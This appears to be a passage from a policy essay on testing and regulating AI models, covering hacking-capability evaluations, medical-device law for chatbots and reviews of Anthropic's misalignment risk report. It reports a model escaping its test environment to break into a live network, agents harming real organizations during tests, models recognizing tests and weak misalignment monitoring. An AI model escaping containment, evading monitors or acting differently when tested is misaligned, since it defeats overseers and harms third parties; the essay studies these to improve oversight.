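1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

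In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier AISI network in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that failed attempts do not alert the victim. AISI's network had no penalty for setting off alarms. A 30% success rate would make a diagnostic tool useless but could still serve an attacker well. OpenAI similarly gives a model credit on some of its own simulated networks if any of 16 attempts works, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI.

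Test results depend on how much work testers let the model do, as well as on luck. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and its results were still improving when it reached the limit. A tester who allowed a tenth as many tokens would have found the model less capable. An attacker backed by a government could presumably use many more tokens than AISI allowed.

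The software around a model can matter just as much. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, ranked 18 models by how far they got in breaking into a live test network. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap piece of additional software closed the gap and invalidated the ranking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the danger, because attackers use models together with tools. A developer that tests only the bare model could place it below a threshold that it would cross within a week, once a customer added tools.

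Refusals can hide what a model can do, so OpenAI trained them out of one version of GPT-4o. Shevlane and colleagues warned that evaluators may learn little about the underlying model from results on the finished, safety-trained version. Developers can also use a test of the underlying ability to work out how strong the safeguards have to be.

A test that searches for a model's best performance does not estimate how often people will come to harm, and a reader who takes its result for a forecast will be too frightened. A forecast would also need to cover how many people want to attack, what they could do without the model, and how well their targets defend themselves.

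### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI delayed Astra and then sold it to the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to make it generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, found the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Earlier models could already find flaws in software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, were most concerned that Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into complete attacks, and they name this ability as a main reason for the restriction.

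Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organizations that maintain widely used software access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations joined them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second network that simulated industrial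 equipment, although The Decoder later reported that Mythos Preview had cleared both. Neither network had active defenders, so AISI would not say whether the model could defeat a well-defended system. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy.

Some critics suspected that the announcement was meant to generate publicity. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought it was overhyped. Outsiders could not try the model, and it was unclear under what conditions it had found the flaws and how much people had helped. AISI's tests partly address this complaint, since AISI had access to the model and chose its own tasks.

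In June 2026 Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. On this index Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equally good, partly because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

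Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If Anthropic had given some of its partners an older model and the same budget, it could have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the money, as randomized trials in medicine separate the effect of a treatment from other causes.

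The evidence therefore supports the decision fairly well, because Anthropic was most worried about the ability to exploit flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, a blog post from the time, Willison judges the security risks credible and the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade. Anthropic always meant the restriction to be temporary and wanted better ways to detect and block dangerous output before it offered models of this class widely. Later in 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as the strongest models it had released, as measured on hacking tasks.

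### Simulations and real attacks

An obvious objection to all these results is that a simulated attack differs from a real one, just as a medical exam differs from a consultation with a patient. Epoch AI mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe.

One reply is to test models against real targets in the laboratory. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of this kind, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI on the test, so it was not entirely independent. Like AISI's results, these show that the newer model is much better. But it still failed more than half of the challenges, which its perfect score on Zero Energy could obscure.

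Accidents have provided stronger evidence that such abilities work outside simulations. Booz Allen describes a model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and broke into another organization's live network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, disclosed that agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking test. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test could cause harm.

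None of this establishes how much damage criminals will do with a given model. GPT-5.5's quiet launch is relevant to that question, but it is weak evidence about a stronger model or one with its safeguards removed. Epoch AI thought that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, software makers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

### Hazards that nobody thought of

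Testers can only write tests for dangers that someone has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues admitted this, and added that a very capable model might find ways to reach its goals that people had not imagined. They also admitted that the danger depends on conditions outside the laboratory, such as other tools that appear after the model's release.

Open-ended tasks help a little. AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. This can reveal an unexpected method, but only for a kind of harm that AISI already had in mind. Tests of general abilities, such as carrying out a long plan or adapting to setbacks, cover more kinds of harm because many harms would require those abilities. But it is harder to base a decision on their results, since the same abilities make a model useful.

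Shevlane and colleagues proposed a gradual release for this reason. A developer would start with a few users, watch for surprises, write new tests based on them, and widen access as evidence accumulated. It could withdraw the model at any time, as long as it had not released the weights. They also worried that people would trust good results too much, and called testing necessary but not sufficient.

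Making any of this compulsory would require a law. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside testers may be unable to verify that a model is safe to release, and that a company does not have to listen to them. Shevlane and colleagues had already asked governments to require external audits of highly capable general-purpose models, and to make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks.

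## Whether a general-purpose model has an intended use to test

AISI could test the Astra models for hacking without asking what OpenAI meant them for, but the designers of a clinical trial have to know which patients the product is for, who will operate it and what it should improve. Under medical device law, those answers come mainly from the maker, and the maker of a general-purpose model can often avoid giving any.

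### How a maker's claims become legal duties

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Two companies could therefore sell the same program and have to provide different evidence. The program is probably not a device if a company offers it to healthy people as an exercise coach, but it is a device if a company offers it as a treatment for heart failure.

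The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of software that Congress has excluded from the definition. They include programs for hospital administration, keeping health records and encouraging a healthy lifestyle. Congress also excluded some software that advises health professionals, as long as they can check the basis of the advice themselves. That exclusion doesn't cover advice to patients.

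The FDA puts each device in Class I, II or III, from low to high risk. Most AI devices are in Class II, and most have reached the market because the FDA found them substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Intended use is one of the things the FDA compares. A Class III device normally needs clinical evidence before the FDA will approve it. A bolder claim can therefore require a company to run a trial, which gives companies a reason to claim little.

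The FDA can consider more than the maker's stated intent when it decides what a product's intended use is. It can also look at the product's design, how the company distributes it, and whether the company knows how customers actually use it. But under the FDA's regulation on intended use, since 2021, an authorized device does not acquire a new intended use merely because the company knows that health professionals use it that way.

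British and EU law use the term "intended purpose". The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines it by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published by the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and devices, describes the British rule similarly. As written, these rules make European regulators depend more on the manufacturer's own documents than the FDA does.

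### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the consumer tool from the triage dispute described earlier. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI promises to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. It also says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile of the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that this disclaimer should not prevent the FDA from regulating ChatGPT Health. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and some users will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a persistent cough instead of seeing a doctor. Martin and Peile reason that if OpenAI has built nothing to stop them, that omission is a deliberate design choice, and the FDA may treat design as evidence of intent. One function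 intended for diagnosis would put the product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only encourage healthy habits.

The argument that a missing barrier establishes intent is persuasive for a product that reads a user's own records and fits its answers to them, since OpenAI chose to build it that way. But ordinary ChatGPT and every competing chatbot will also discuss a cough. If the argument holds for them too, nearly all general-purpose chatbots are medical devices, and their makers would have to give the FDA evidence for a use they never advertised. Some people would welcome that result, but it would be a big change to base on a theory about intent.

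Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) take a narrower position in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, arguing that a language model should count as a regulated device when it does the work of a therapist. Because this test depends on what the model does, a disclaimer would not exempt it, and a chatbot that merely answers a question about sleep would not count. Someone would still have to decide when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy.

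The FDA has not accepted either argument so far. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's purview. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer it quoted, said most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. The glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and said it did not have to submit the feature to the FDA first. The present rules therefore require less of the chatbots that the public uses most than of a small company that openly claims to manage one disease, which has to prove its claim.

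### Why instructions don't settle the matter

A maker can tell a model to stay within its intended use, but the model may not comply. In a similar test, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, examined whether two popular models would give a clinician the kind of advice that would make the models medical devices. Both readily did so in a range of scenarios. According to Penn LDI, the health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Weissman is a fellow, this happened even when the researchers had directed the models not to, and most often in simulated emergencies.

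The instruction's failure in emergencies is awkward because Congress excluded advice to professionals on the condition that they could check its basis, and a doctor with a collapsing patient has little time to check anything. But a refusal might be worse for that patient. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones probably follow such instructions better, but a maker would have to test how much better.

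Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, find that even models adapted to medicine with extra training fit EU medical device law badly. The law expects a manufacturer to define the intended use first. The later steps, which are to estimate the risks of that use, reduce them, and watch for new ones after sale, all depend on that definition.

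Their example is an imaginary tool that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. It is meant for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, not for emergency care. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks about cancer, as the manufacturer expected. Another uploads an X-ray with the patient's notes and asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. If the model answers, it has in effect become a tool for lung disease in general, although the manufacturer hasn't changed anything. Its risk estimates for cancer referrals may be of little use for abscesses.

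Onitiu and colleagues propose that manufacturers derive a defensible intended use from the people likely to use the model, the tasks those people might give it and the ways it could go wrong. This is sensible, but it leaves a long list of tasks, and somebody still has to decide how many of them need testing.

### UpDoc and the narrow route

UpDoc, an American company, avoided most of these difficulties by seeking clearance for only a narrow use. The FDA cleared its software for managing type 2 diabetes medication in December 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a clinician first specifies the treatment plan. Patients then report their data by voice or chat, and the software gives them new instructions under that plan.

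This product is much easier to test than a chatbot that will talk about anything. The plan determines the right instruction for each set of readings, so a tester can check whether the software recorded the readings correctly and gave the matching instruction. A trial can also measure a specific outcome, such as blood sugar. Patients may still bring up other subjects, but the company can treat that as a fault to contain, whereas talking about whatever users bring up is more or less the service ChatGPT Health provides.

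UpDoc describes the software as the first cleared medical device in which a large language model deals with patients. Official statements seem to contradict this. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device, and a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive the same in September. Perhaps officials don't count a product as a generative AI device if its language model handles the conversation while a clinician's plan governs the treatment. If that guess is right, the clearance gives little guidance to a company whose model would make the medical judgments itself.

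### Two products on the British border

The MHRA has looked for the border by discussing real products. On 5 February 2026 its AI Airlock programme, which lets companies and regulators work through such problems together, held a workshop on intended purpose with participants from industry, medicine, universities, government and patient groups. Their conclusions are not MHRA policy.

One of the products was Nu, a health coach from the digital healthcare company Numan. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool, not a medical device, but plans to have it explain users' blood test results. Participants thought Nu might become a device once it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, but they could not define the boundary exactly. Existing rules do not make clear, for instance, whether telling users they are anaemic is a diagnosis while telling them they have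 low iron is information. Participants thought even advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, ordinarily a lifestyle tip, might be medical if the user was taking an obesity drug.

The other product, which TORTUS has declared a Class I device, listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. It would probably move to a higher class if it began to support diagnosis, and a summary can do that gradually, for example by emphasising one symptom and leaving out another. Participants also worried that clinicians who found the notes accurate would stop checking them, which could weaken TORTUS's safety case because it depends partly on those checks.

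Participants agreed with Martin and Peile that a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is insufficient, and that a product's status should depend on what it does. But they felt that a product looked more like a medical device if it said "You have this disease" than if it said "You may have this disease". A developer could quickly train a model to say "may", and frightened users would probably understand much the same thing. The MHRA's summary of the law is stricter, since even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the public uses the product.

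The participants preferred technical barriers to disclaimers, such as limiting a product to a fixed set of uses or switching off diagnostic answers. But if a regulated product refuses to discuss a blood test, users can turn to a general-purpose chatbot that will, and a rule meant to protect patients will have sent them to the less tested tool. The participants proposed that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice altogether. That would be hard to enforce, and some people with no easy access to a doctor would lose advice they value.

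### The FDA's proposal to examine devices like doctors

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the agency explicitly left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. Policy could be years away, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and didn't issue final guidance on one of the main ideas, plans for changing a device after sale, until August 2025.

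*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts the functions of a device on a grid. One axis is what the function does, and it has four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. Software for diabetes might explain a blood sugar reading, tell the patient to change a dose, change the dose while a nurse supervises, or change it alone. The other axis is how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, compares the grid with the standard engineering practice of judging a risk by its probability and severity, since errors are more likely to cause harm when fewer people can check the output before it affects the patient.

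The grid deals with disclaimers better than the British workshop did, because the FDA accepts that an instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added. But the grid applies only to devices, and the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out this gap and adds that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

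The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to pre-sale evidence. Traditional software testing runs a representative sample of inputs and checks the outputs. The FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative AI because the range of inputs and outputs may be too large. Medical schools have a similar problem. No student can face every possible case before graduating, so schools rely on examinations and supervised practice.

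The device would first take a set of benchmarks, the equivalent of the examination. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists the five areas they would cover: clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication, and performance across different populations. The second part, clinical confirmation, would look for problems that benchmarks miss. Depending on the risk, it could mean running the device on past patients' data, silent deployment, staged conversations with people playing patients, review by clinicians, or a prospective study. As the earlier comparison of study designs explained, some of these methods provide much stronger evidence than others, so the strength of the confirmation would depend heavily on which one the FDA required.

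To pass, a device might have to do as well as a panel of qualified clinicians or as the median clinician. If it assists a doctor, the FDA could test the doctor and device together against that standard. An average can mislead, though, because a device that makes as many mistakes as the median doctor may make them in different situations, including some where patients and colleagues have learned to trust a doctor.

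According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA would evaluate the finished product in the form that patients or clinicians will use, not the underlying model alone. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model. Evaluating the finished product fits the evidence from the UK trial, in which the models did much better alone than with users. It also means the FDA would not look for abilities unrelated to the product, such as hacking.

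### What the commenters wanted

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice (*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists). Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups wanted the technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Some lawyers questioned whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

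The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is one of the more detailed letters. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and developers of general-purpose models, supports the idea of two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Without these, it expects companies to describe similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. Intended use has already had that effect, judging by the number of companies that have kept to administrative tools.

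The Chamber also makes a good point that the FDA should count the harm of sending people to a doctor unnecessarily, along with the harm of failing to send those who need one.

The Chamber's objection about patients is weaker. The FDA's paper suggests stricter controls on functions that patients use directly, because people without medical training are worse at noticing errors (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The Chamber doesn't want the FDA to presume a higher risk just because the user is a patient, and would look instead at what the output leads to. A list of questions for next month's appointment is indeed less risky than an instruction to change a dose today. But people in the UK trial chose from the chatbots' suggested conditions little better than chance. A company that thinks its patients will do better can test whether they do.

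The letter objects most fundamentally to the word "competency". The Chamber wants companies to show how a device performs defined tasks under its intended conditions of use, without implying that it has general competence.

### Borrowing a boundary from self-driving cars

Engineers of self-driving cars specify more exactly where a system may be used. They define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may run. For a robotaxi, this might be certain mapped streets, below a certain speed, in daylight and without snow. The company tests the car in those conditions. If it starts to snow, the car has to stop safely or hand over to a person.

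Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in safety-critical systems, proposed applying the idea to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which she wrote at the security company Trail of Bits. She argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model's safety in the abstract, because such a model has so many possible applications, each with its own hazards. In her view, developers should therefore define the domain first, then work out what could go wrong in it and how much risk is tolerable.

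An operational design domain is more useful than a statement of intended use when the system can detect that it has left the domain and respond safely. Software described in its manual as "for adults with type 2 diabetes" may have no way to detect that the user is a child. For a medical chatbot, the domain might include the user's age, the language, the condition, the permitted questions, and whether a clinician reads the answer.

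Limits on a chatbot's topics are harder to enforce than limits on where, how fast or in what weather a car may drive. A car can measure its position and speed, but a chatbot has to infer from a few typed words whether "my chest feels funny" belongs to a conversation about diabetes, and that inference can be wrong. A tester would therefore want to measure how often the product gives a bad answer inside its domain and how often it fails to detect that a question is outside it.

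Stating a domain also doesn't stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights from using the model outside it. Khlaaf's approach can make a product testable, but the underlying model's hazardous abilities need a separate test.

### Can anyone validate a range of competences?

The FDA's proposal assumes that good results on a sample of medical work are evidence about the rest. The Chamber's letter favors testing task by task, but its example tasks include developing an assessment and recognizing when a patient needs more urgent care, each of which covers a large part of medicine. The two sides are closer than their wording suggests, because both need to know how far results on tested cases carry over to untested ones.

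Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a device handles 100 kinds of medical problem, equally common, and a regulator wants 95% confidence that it makes serious errors in fewer than 1% of cases. For one kind of problem, 299 randomly chosen cases without a serious error are enough, because a device with a true error rate of 1% would get through that many only about 5% of the time:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

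Doing this for all 100 problems would take 29,900 cases, with experts to grade every answer. A competency test could instead draw 299 cases from the whole range. If the device makes no serious errors, the regulator can be equally confident about its overall error rate. But suppose the device goes badly wrong in one out of ten cases of meningitis, one of the 100 problems. Those failures make up only 0.1% of all cases, and the chance that the test includes none of them is:

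0.999^299 ≈ 0.74

The test would miss the problem about three times in four. A larger sample would help, as would deliberately including more cases of dangerous illnesses, but a tester can only choose extra cases to target weaknesses that somebody suspects.

Examiners of doctors accept the same gap. They can do so partly because a person's abilities tend to go together, so a doctor who handles difficult heart cases well is unlikely to be incompetent with kidney disease, and partly because doctors often know when a case is beyond their ability. There is less reason to assume either about a language model. In the UK trial, exam scores predicted little about results with users, and two similar descriptions of a brain bleed received opposite advice, although newer models may be more consistent.

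A trial can also test a whole range of uses at once, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did. This is a legitimate way to test a broad product, but even a clearer result couldn't have shown that the tool was reliable for any one uncommon disease.

Regulators could settle part of the question by experiment. A company would state its product's domain, and someone else would draw tasks from it at random. The company would test the product on half the tasks and use the results to predict its error rates on the other half, including how much those rates would vary between tasks. Clinicians would then try the product on the remaining tasks, at first without letting its output affect care and later with patients. If accuracy averaged 90% and varied by only a couple of points between tasks, a sample would be a fair guide to the untested tasks. If accuracy unexpectedly fell to 60% on some tasks, regulators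 would have to require separate evidence for each important task.

The experiment needs a list of tasks to draw from. UpDoc could supply one easily, and the maker of a general medical assistant could probably do it with some effort. The developer of a bare general-purpose model can't, because people keep finding new things to do with it.

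## Proving that a system works versus ruling out a hazard

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult did not show that the tool helped patients. A regulator that treated it like a new drug would refuse to approve it, because drug regulators presume that a product does nothing until a trial shows a benefit. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk after a weapons test and released the model. Both studies found little effect, which would keep AI Consult off the market under drug rules but supported the release of GPT-4o.

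A hazard rule should assume that the danger is present until someone rules it out, but in practice a model often passes because testers looked for the danger and did not find it. This gives companies less reason to test carefully. A small or careless trial may miss a real benefit or a real danger, which hurts a company that has to show a benefit but can help one that only has to report no sign of danger.

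### From safety to efficacy in drug law

When the US government began to review drugs before sale, it reviewed them only for safety. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had dissolved the active ingredient in a poisonous liquid without checking whether it was safe to drink. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could start selling it without the FDA's approval if the agency raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days.

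Congress changed the drug rules in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments made FDA approval compulsory and required substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that a drug did what its maker claimed. This was a rule about efficacy made in response to a safety disaster, and thalidomide would probably have passed an efficacy trial because it did help people sleep.

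Tests for dangerous capabilities still work roughly as drug review did after 1938, because a developer can release a model unless someone finds a reason to stop it in time. That time can be very short. For example, AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and could not block it.

The AI Now Institute likes the current system of drug regulation partly because the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. When the institute wrote in 2024, most AI products in the US reached the market without any standard evaluation. Journalists, researchers and whistleblowers had to discover the failures, and regulators often acted too late to repair the harm. The institute does not think red-teaming shifts the burden of proof to companies, because they choose their own measures and look only for weaknesses, so a product can pass red-teaming without anyone having shown that it works.

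### One trial read in two ways

Suppose that researchers ask 200 people without training to attempt a harmless stand-in for a hazardous laboratory task. They choose 100 of them at random to have help from AI. Ten people with AI succeed (10%), and eight without it (8%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.02 ± 0.08

The confidence interval runs from about −6 to +10 percentage points. It includes zero, so the trial has not shown an effect, and a company could truthfully announce that researchers found no significant uplift. But the interval also includes a rise from 8% to 18%, which would mean AI had more than doubled people's chances of success.

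To rule out the hazard, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest effect that still counts as harmless. They must set it before seeing the results, or they could pick one that the results happen to meet. Medical researchers use a similar margin to show that a new antibiotic is not appreciably worse than an old one. If the margin here is 5 points, the upper end of the interval has to be below 5, but it is about 10. The trial has therefore neither shown an effect nor ruled out a dangerous one.

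With 2,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. The researchers could then report both that AI helps people with the task and that the help is within the margin. A newspaper that reported only the first finding would alarm readers more than the trial justified.

Statistics cannot determine the margin. If 40 people a year attempted the real task and AI raised their success rate by 5 percentage points, two more would succeed each year on average. That might be tolerable for a minor fraud, but hardly for making a contagious pathogen. A margin of zero doesn't solve the problem, because a trial could meet it only by showing that AI made people worse at the task.

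### What a claim of exclusion assumes

Even a narrow interval describes only the task in the trial. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what a developer has to assume before concluding from a model's poor test results that it is safe. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that has long warned about losing control of advanced AI.

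The developer has to assume its threat models are complete. To test for misuse, testers need to think of every route a malicious person could find. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible with help from specialists, though difficult if the attacker is a government. They are more pessimistic about a model acting on its own, since it might find a route no person has thought of.

The test tasks must also represent the real harm well enough that a model that fails them cannot cause it. A model that can't find unknown flaws in software might still get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password. A test can therefore be good at confirming a danger but poor at ruling it out. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's Zero Energy network, but it solved 34 of Irregular's challenges against real targets.

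Testers also have to elicit the model's abilities adequately. In tests for misuse, they can gain an advantage over attackers by using a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. They lose much of this advantage if the developer publishes the weights. To find out what a model could do on its own, testers have to get close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to confirm that they have done so. Finally, the model has to behave in the test as it would outside it. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, questioned this assumption when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, because models may recognize tests.

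Developers need further assumptions when they use today's tests to prepare for later models. They usually look for an ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find it. This fails if a model can acquire the dangerous ability without the earlier one, or if it acquires both between two rounds of testing. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently rule out either possibility.

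Recent progress in hacking supports their caution. In spring 2026, models finished AISI's easier network in some attempts, and by November they beat the hardened one in every completed run.

Barnett and Thiergart want the law to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. If the experts find the justification inadequate, development of a high-risk system should stop. They argue that nobody can yet justify the assumptions about models acting on their own, so applying this rule strictly would halt work on most advanced models. Developers would also have no obvious experiment to run that would let them resume. Publishing the assumptions is much easier, and Anthropic has since done something like it voluntarily.

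### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to 15 July, presents an argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer does not want, as a series of numbered claims. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that its "threat modeling is sufficient". It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as a sudden change in abilities as models grow. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

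In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

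The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but did neither.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the doubt about detection is serious. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned. A test that would catch the problem 95% of the time, and never raises false alarms, finds nothing. The expert should now put the chance at about 0.6%. If the test would catch the problem only 30% of the time, the same clean result should lower the estimate much less:

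(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07

The expert's estimate started at 10% and has fallen only to 7%. Nobody can tell how reassuring a clean result is without knowing how often the test would catch the problem.

If an argument that a system is safe relies on safeguards, someone has to check that the safeguards are running. In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations, about 133 million in all, between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web considered this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating.

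The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited becomes weaker with every stronger model. One reason to expect stronger models soon is the use of AI to automate AI research, which METR has examined. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

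In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about keeping control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that test. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than company staff from faster development, can reach their own conclusions.

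### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if everyone agreed that a risk was low, somebody would still have to decide whether it was low enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of making that decision themselves and of accepting more risk than safety engineers would. The paper is mainly about military AI, but the charge applies equally to decisions about releasing models.

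Nuclear power is their model of how to do it properly. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed some of the first numerical methods for judging such risks. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life, and a design target of one per 100 million. In a country of 340 million people, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target three or four. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave others to decide which to accept.

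Starr's target can also apply to a single disaster. A disaster that killed 34,000 people would meet it only if its probability were at most one in 10,000 per year. The public cannot tell from a rating of "low" or "very low" whether a model meets such a standard, and no capability test described so far could show that it does.

Companies can also change their own limits. Anthropic says it has updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons since its previous risk report. It may have had good reasons for both updates, but a nuclear operator is not allowed to change its own safety limits.

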